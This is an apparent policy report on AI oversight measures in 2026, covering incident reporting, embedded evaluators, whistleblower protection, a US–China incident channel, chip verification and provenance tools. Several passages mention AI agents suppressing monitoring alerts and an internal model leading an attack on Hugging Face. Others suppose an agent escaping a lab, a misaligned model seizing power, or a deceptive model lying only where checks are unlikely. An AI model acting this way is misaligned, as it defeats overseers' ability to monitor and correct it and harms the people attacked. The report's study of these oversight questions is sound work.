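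Bonta's case draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A company that kept quiet about such a failure would have given him less evidence. Aviation has partly addressed this problem. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, and the regulator usually waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. A similar system might encourage AI companies to report near misses, but it would be a mistake for it to also excuse a company that had ignored its own warnings.

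The United States has no federal equivalent. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no federal law or regulation specifically makes AI companies report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Congress has plenty of proposals:

- PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026) describes a June bill on reporting dangerous capabilities.
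- The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would add independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- Anthropic has circulated a draft under which registered evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger to the Department of Commerce. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that it would also override some state laws.
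- A November bill would have the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. Its sponsor, Josh Gottheimer, argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports.

Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). Democrats won both chambers in November. Crowell & Moring finds support for frontier AI rules in both parties but expects divided government to leave their scope and timing uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues think the states may move faster (*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

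### Evaluators inside the companies

A reporting law works only if the company notices the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues for putting outside evaluators inside companies to look for problems. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they deceive their developers, explains that evaluators have usually received a finished model shortly before its release. By then the company may have used it internally for months. Much of the danger also depends on whether monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond to an alert, which testers can't learn from the model alone. Tests of a finished model couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened earlier in development.

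On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators the kind of access Anthropic's employees have, and Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI. Later that month six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that includes working with outside auditors or evaluators.

The difficult part was deciding who controls what the evaluators publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that, on 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict editorial control. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to competitors. That fear is reasonable, but outsiders may need some of the same information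 to judge a model's risk.

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR had begun work inside the company. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo will put six people in the company for four months, and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will have six weeks from early December. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for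 OpenAI's own researchers.

The table compares the terms of three of these arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Broadly that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models and selected safety tests |
| What the company may remove from reports | Narrow categories, such as customer data | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
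| Can evaluators explain how removals limit their conclusions? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's terms are stronger, but METR is the only evaluator that has them. Other groups, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, still need Anthropic's permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's staff can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap because an internal model led the attack on Hugging Face. Transluce describes its access as not comparable to an employee's, but it will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

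Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects that OpenAI's assessors can't read the company's internal Slack messages. She adds that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this work and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the groups. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilots because nobody forced OpenAI to run them, but concludes that they don't meet Altman's pledge.

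Embedded evaluation is too new to have much of a record, but earlier work shows how much the terms of a review can matter. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, companies shared their most capable internal models, then approved which non-public facts METR could reveal. In October METR reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report under an old agreement that let Anthropic veto publication. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic removed nothing and that the reviewers changed no conclusions. This is reassuring about that review, but readers would not have seen a review that Anthropic vetoed.

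The best argument for outside access is the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents attacked. But Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the investigators had only six days on site. They had so many records to read that they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as having "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) More time and staff might have helped as much as wider access.

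Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who evaluates them, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that this could matter a great deal. Factories there had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) studied 473 of these factories. For a randomly chosen group, they assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund, and had a second team recheck some of the readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

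A chimney is much easier to recheck than a judgement about whether a model is deceiving its developer, but the principle still applies. AI companies could adopt part of it now by paying into a common fund that assigns evaluators. Transluce has avoided one conflict of interest by refusing payment from OpenAI, although OpenAI covers its computing costs. But somebody has to pay evaluators' salaries, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes a computer scientist, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who sees no viable business model for them yet.

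### Protecting employees who speak up

Evaluators learn a lot from employees, who may hesitate to talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three people in October, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, told CNBC they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni also wrote that his former colleagues were now afraid to speak.

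SB 53 would not necessarily protect someone in their position. It covers employees whose job involves managing the risk of critical incidents, and it protects what they tell the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not what they tell an outside evaluator. Illinois law is broader in one respect. Since January 2025, it has protected employees in any industry who disclose what they believe in good faith is a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In August 2026, the EU extended its general whistleblower protections to reports of AI Act breaches.

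The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect current and former employees and contractors throughout the United States who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that it is still pending.

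Research on corporate fraud suggests that whistleblower laws protect a real source of information. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees revealed 17% of the cases, auditors 10% and the financial regulator 7%. The usual objection to these laws is that employees may leak trade secrets or misread evidence they only partly understand. A confidential channel to a regulator addresses most of this objection because the regulator can check a claim before anyone publishes it, but the regulator needs enough technical staff to do so.

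### Between the United States and China

At a summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). They also agreed to hold talks on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Such a channel could help in a crisis like the NATO example. If an AI agent escaped from an American laboratory and attacked a Chinese power company, the United States could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack.

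The two governments were still creating the channel on 11 November, according to Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), which summarises a speech by US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Later that month Bessent said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made using AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that none of the written statements after the talks mentioned this agreement, so outsiders can't tell exactly what each side thinks it promised.

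The main objection, raised by Lee and Hedlin, is that companies don't have to give either government the information the channel would carry. The main American testing agency has a budget of $15 million, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but several ministries share responsibility and no specialised body assesses advanced models. A supporter could reply that the largest incidents tend to become public anyway, and that a channel would give each government a reason to demand reports from its own companies.

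Hotlines also work only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence chiefs and China declined. Hotlines can still help. Washington and Moscow have had one since 1963 and used it during the Arab–Israeli war of 1967. They are most useful to governments that already want to avoid a war and need a quick way to show it.

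If the two countries agreed to limit AI development, each would want proof that the other was complying. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training, and that the developer keep records showing how it produced that model. Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips and check the snapshots against the records. If a forbidden project used 1% of a country's declared chips, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99^300).

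Random sampling of declared chips can't find a chip that inspectors don't know about, so the method also requires tracking chips from the factory onwards. Lau and colleagues mention allegations that Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, helped supply China with restricted chips, which suggests that tracking could be hard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, therefore combines six methods, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes, so that anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

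No pair of rivals has tried these designs, and no agreement yet exists that they could be used to verify. Each side would also have to trust the equipment. In July 2025 Chinese officials summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips contained hidden controls, which the company denied. Joint inspection of every device before installation might reduce such fears.

### Helping the public judge claims

Provenance standards let people check where a picture or video came from. The best-known standard is Content Credentials. A camera or editing program computes a short digital fingerprint of the file and signs it with a secret key. Changing the file changes its fingerprint, so anyone who checks the signature can easily detect later tampering. In the NATO crisis, Russian officials could have confirmed that the secretary general's message came from NATO, but they would still have had to decide whether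 he was telling the truth.

Provenance records can't inform users if platforms discard them. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with one type of record, Content Credentials, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told users that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice where few would look. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users provenance information. That could help a great deal with content from companies and newsrooms that are willing to attach records, but propagandists can use tools that leave none.

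On X, volunteers can write notes that correct misleading posts. A simple majority vote would let the largest political group decide which notes appear, so X looks for notes that people with different views find helpful. Its program explains each rating with the equation

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n,

where μ is the average rating, i_u is how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. What remains is i_n, the note's own helpfulness. If left-wing raters love a note and right-wing raters hate it, the last term accounts for most of the pattern and i_n stays low. A note normally appears only if i_n is at least about 0.4.

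*Community Notes Reduce Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared. Over a post's whole life, the reduction was only about 12%, because most reposts happened before the note appeared. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas estimated in 2025 that X had published fewer than 10% of the notes volunteers wrote. Notes therefore slow some falsehoods late in their spread, but they won't help an official who has an hour to make a decision.

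Warnings given in advance avoid this delay by teaching people to recognise common tricks, such as false dilemmas, before they meet them. In *Psychological Inoculation Improves Resilience Against Misinformation on Social Media* (2022), Roozenbeek and colleagues showed short videos as advertisements on YouTube, and viewers became about 5% better at recognising the tricks. In experiments with more than 11,000 people, Maertens and colleagues (2025) found that such training wears off as people forget it, though some kinds last about a month and reminders help. The effect is small, but advertisements are cheap and can reach millions of people.

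Games that teach people to spot misinformation may seem to work partly because they make players more suspicious. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments with these games and found that players had mostly become more likely to call any headline false, and were no better at telling true headlines from false ones. People trained this way might also dismiss a real warning about AI.

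Talking to an AI can change beliefs much more, as in the conspiracy-theory experiments by Costello, Pennycook and Rand described earlier. But in *Large Language Models Can Effectively Convince People to Believe Conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to argue either for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about, and the model raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it. A further conversation reversed the increase, and telling the model to use only accurate information made it much less persuasive when it argued for the conspiracy theory. Whether a chatbot corrects false beliefs therefore depends on who writes its instructions. It also depends on people choosing to talk to it, and those most attached to a false belief may not.

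### AI tools for better reasoning

Finnveden wants AI to become good at finding out what is true before it becomes good at more dangerous things. He fears the opposite will happen by default, because developers improve AI fastest on tasks with quick feedback. Engineers soon discover whether a new weapon works, but it may take decades to learn whether advice about an AI treaty was sound. Governments could therefore face the problems that AI creates before AI can help solve them.

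Useful abilities can also be dangerous, since a system that predicts events well could help to plan a war. In response, Finnveden would rather help people draw out abilities that models already have than make models more capable, partly because a misaligned model could use its hidden abilities to seize power. He also favours work on forecasting over programming, which companies will pay for anyway. He admits that better ways of drawing out a model's abilities would also speed up AI research, but he thinks the benefit is worth it.

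Forecasting is the most developed of these tools. In October 2025, the best AI model on the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101. Superforecasters did better, at 0.081, and the institute projected that AI would catch up around the end of 2026. The report on AIA Forecaster claims that the system matched superforecasters on an earlier version of that test. On a harder set of questions, the system did worse than market prices, but averaging its forecasts with the prices was more accurate than using the prices alone. Its forecasts must therefore have contained information that the prices didn't, which makes them useful even when they are less accurate.

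The evidence on checking claims and tracing sources is thinner. A reader commenting on Forethought's newsletter argues that AI could help most here, because much of the work is clerical. In the earlier example, an AI could find within minutes that the newspaper, the think tank and the adviser had all relied on one company announcement. The same reader thinks motivation is the larger problem, because people who feel threatened may care more about loyalty to their group than about accuracy, and a tracing tool can't change that.

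AI can also help large groups to reason together. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, propose using it to summarise thousands of comments, translate between languages and keep discussions civil, while people make the decisions. Citizens' assemblies usually have only 50 to 200 members, so AI could allow far more people to take part. In an experiment by Tessler and colleagues (*Science*, 2024), groups preferred an AI's summary of their common ground to a human mediator's 56% of the time. Enríquez and colleagues warn that AI models used this way may flatter users and leave minority opinions out of summaries, so a group could believe it had reached a consensus that some members didn't share.

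The hardest question is why anyone should trust an AI's advice about dangerous AI. Finnveden suggests testing methods on the past, such as by giving a model only information from before 2020 and asking it to predict what came next. Developers could also make a model justify each step of an argument, so that people can check the steps without having to trust the model. He adds that governments and opposition parties would need enough expertise of their own to verify what developers tell them. In his later essay, *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?*, he also calls for experiments to distinguish the kinds of argument that lead people towards the truth from those that merely persuade them.

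Checks like these work well against accidental errors. If 5% of a model's answers are wrong, an official who checks 60 at random will find at least one error about 95% of the time. But a deceptive model could answer accurately whenever an answer was easy to check and lie only about the rest, and the same 60 checks would find nothing. Models that recognise tests pose a similar problem. Finnveden hopes people will be able to trust one generation of systems while worrying about the next. Forecasting records can support that trust for short-term questions, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a system would be honest about its own successor.

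### How the proposals compare

The table sets each proposal against the routes to catastrophe it is meant to block, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Proposal | Route it addresses | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Missed warnings | Long use in aviation; too early to judge for AI | In force in California and the EU, New York from January 2027; federal bills pending |
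| Embedded evaluators | Ignorance of what systems can do | Randomised trial of pollution audits; one useful AI investigation | METR at work in Anthropic; limited pilots at OpenAI |
| Whistleblower protection | Missed warnings | Good evidence from corporate fraud | State and EU laws in force; federal bill pending |
| US–China incident channel | Misjudged rivals and false alarms | Mixed record of earlier hotlines | Agreed, but still under construction in November |
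| Technical verification | Misjudged rivals | Designs only | No agreement to verify |
| Provenance standards | False alarms and the liar's dividend | Sound technology, but platforms often ignore it | In partial use |
| Crowd-sourced notes | Blocked political action | 46% fewer reposts afterwards, about 12% overall | In use on X |
| Advance warnings | Blocked political action | Small effects that fade | Occasional campaigns |
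| Corrective dialogue | Blocked political action | Large effects, but falsehoods benefit too | Mostly experiments |
| AI reasoning tools | Loss of the ability to correct errors | Good for short-term forecasts, little on catastrophic risk | Early tools |

### What better information can cost

Some true information is dangerous to spread, a problem the philosopher Nick Bostrom called an "information hazard" in 2011. A detailed account of how a model helped testers design a pathogen would warn governments but also help anyone who wanted to make one. Anthropic gives this as one reason it shows evaluators evidence that it won't publish. In the race models, telling close rivals how capable they are is another hazard, because it can make both more reckless.

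The best compromise is usually to share more with some people than with others. An evaluator might give the full evidence to a regulator and only the conclusion to the public. Companies can abuse this by claiming that an embarrassing result is too dangerous to publish. METR, Apollo and Transluce have the right to say when a company's redactions have weakened their conclusions. This is a useful safeguard, but it works only if readers take such statements seriously and evaluators don't fear losing access for making them.

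Another danger is that governments that fight disinformation may start to decide what counts as true. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026) reports that Poland has opened a national centre to counter disinformation. The centre's head, a former deputy minister, has named a far-right politician as a threat to state security. The head may be right, but a later government could use the same office against its critics. Britain's new National Centre for Information Defence already faces accusations of censorship, and even people who welcome it want the government to spell out what the centre will and won't do. An office that exposed covert foreign operations and published its evidence would be easier to defend than one that judged domestic opinions, such as doubts about superintelligence.

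Too much reporting can also hide the reports that matter. American banks must tell the government about suspicious transactions and risk large fines if they miss one. The economist Előd Takáts showed in a 2011 model that heavy fines lead banks to report almost everything, which makes each report less informative. The 19 banks in a Bank Policy Institute survey filed about 640,000 such reports in 2017, and at the median bank only 4% led to a follow-up from law enforcement. The institute represents banks, which want fewer reporting requirements, but its figures fit the model. AI regulators could avoid some of this problem by using short standard forms, creating separate routes for urgent dangers and minor faults, and hiring more people to read the reports.

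Labels can make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024) told almost 5,000 people in the United States and Britain that some headlines were AI-generated. Participants rated those headlines as less accurate, even if they were true or a human had written them, although the effect was only a third as large as labelling a headline false. Provenance records can also create doubt. In an experiment with 595 people, Feng and colleagues (2023) found that an incomplete or invalid record could lead viewers to disbelieve honest pictures. Officials who issue an emergency warning would therefore need to make sure that its provenance record survives copying and sharing, because a broken record could make people trust the warning less than if it had no record.
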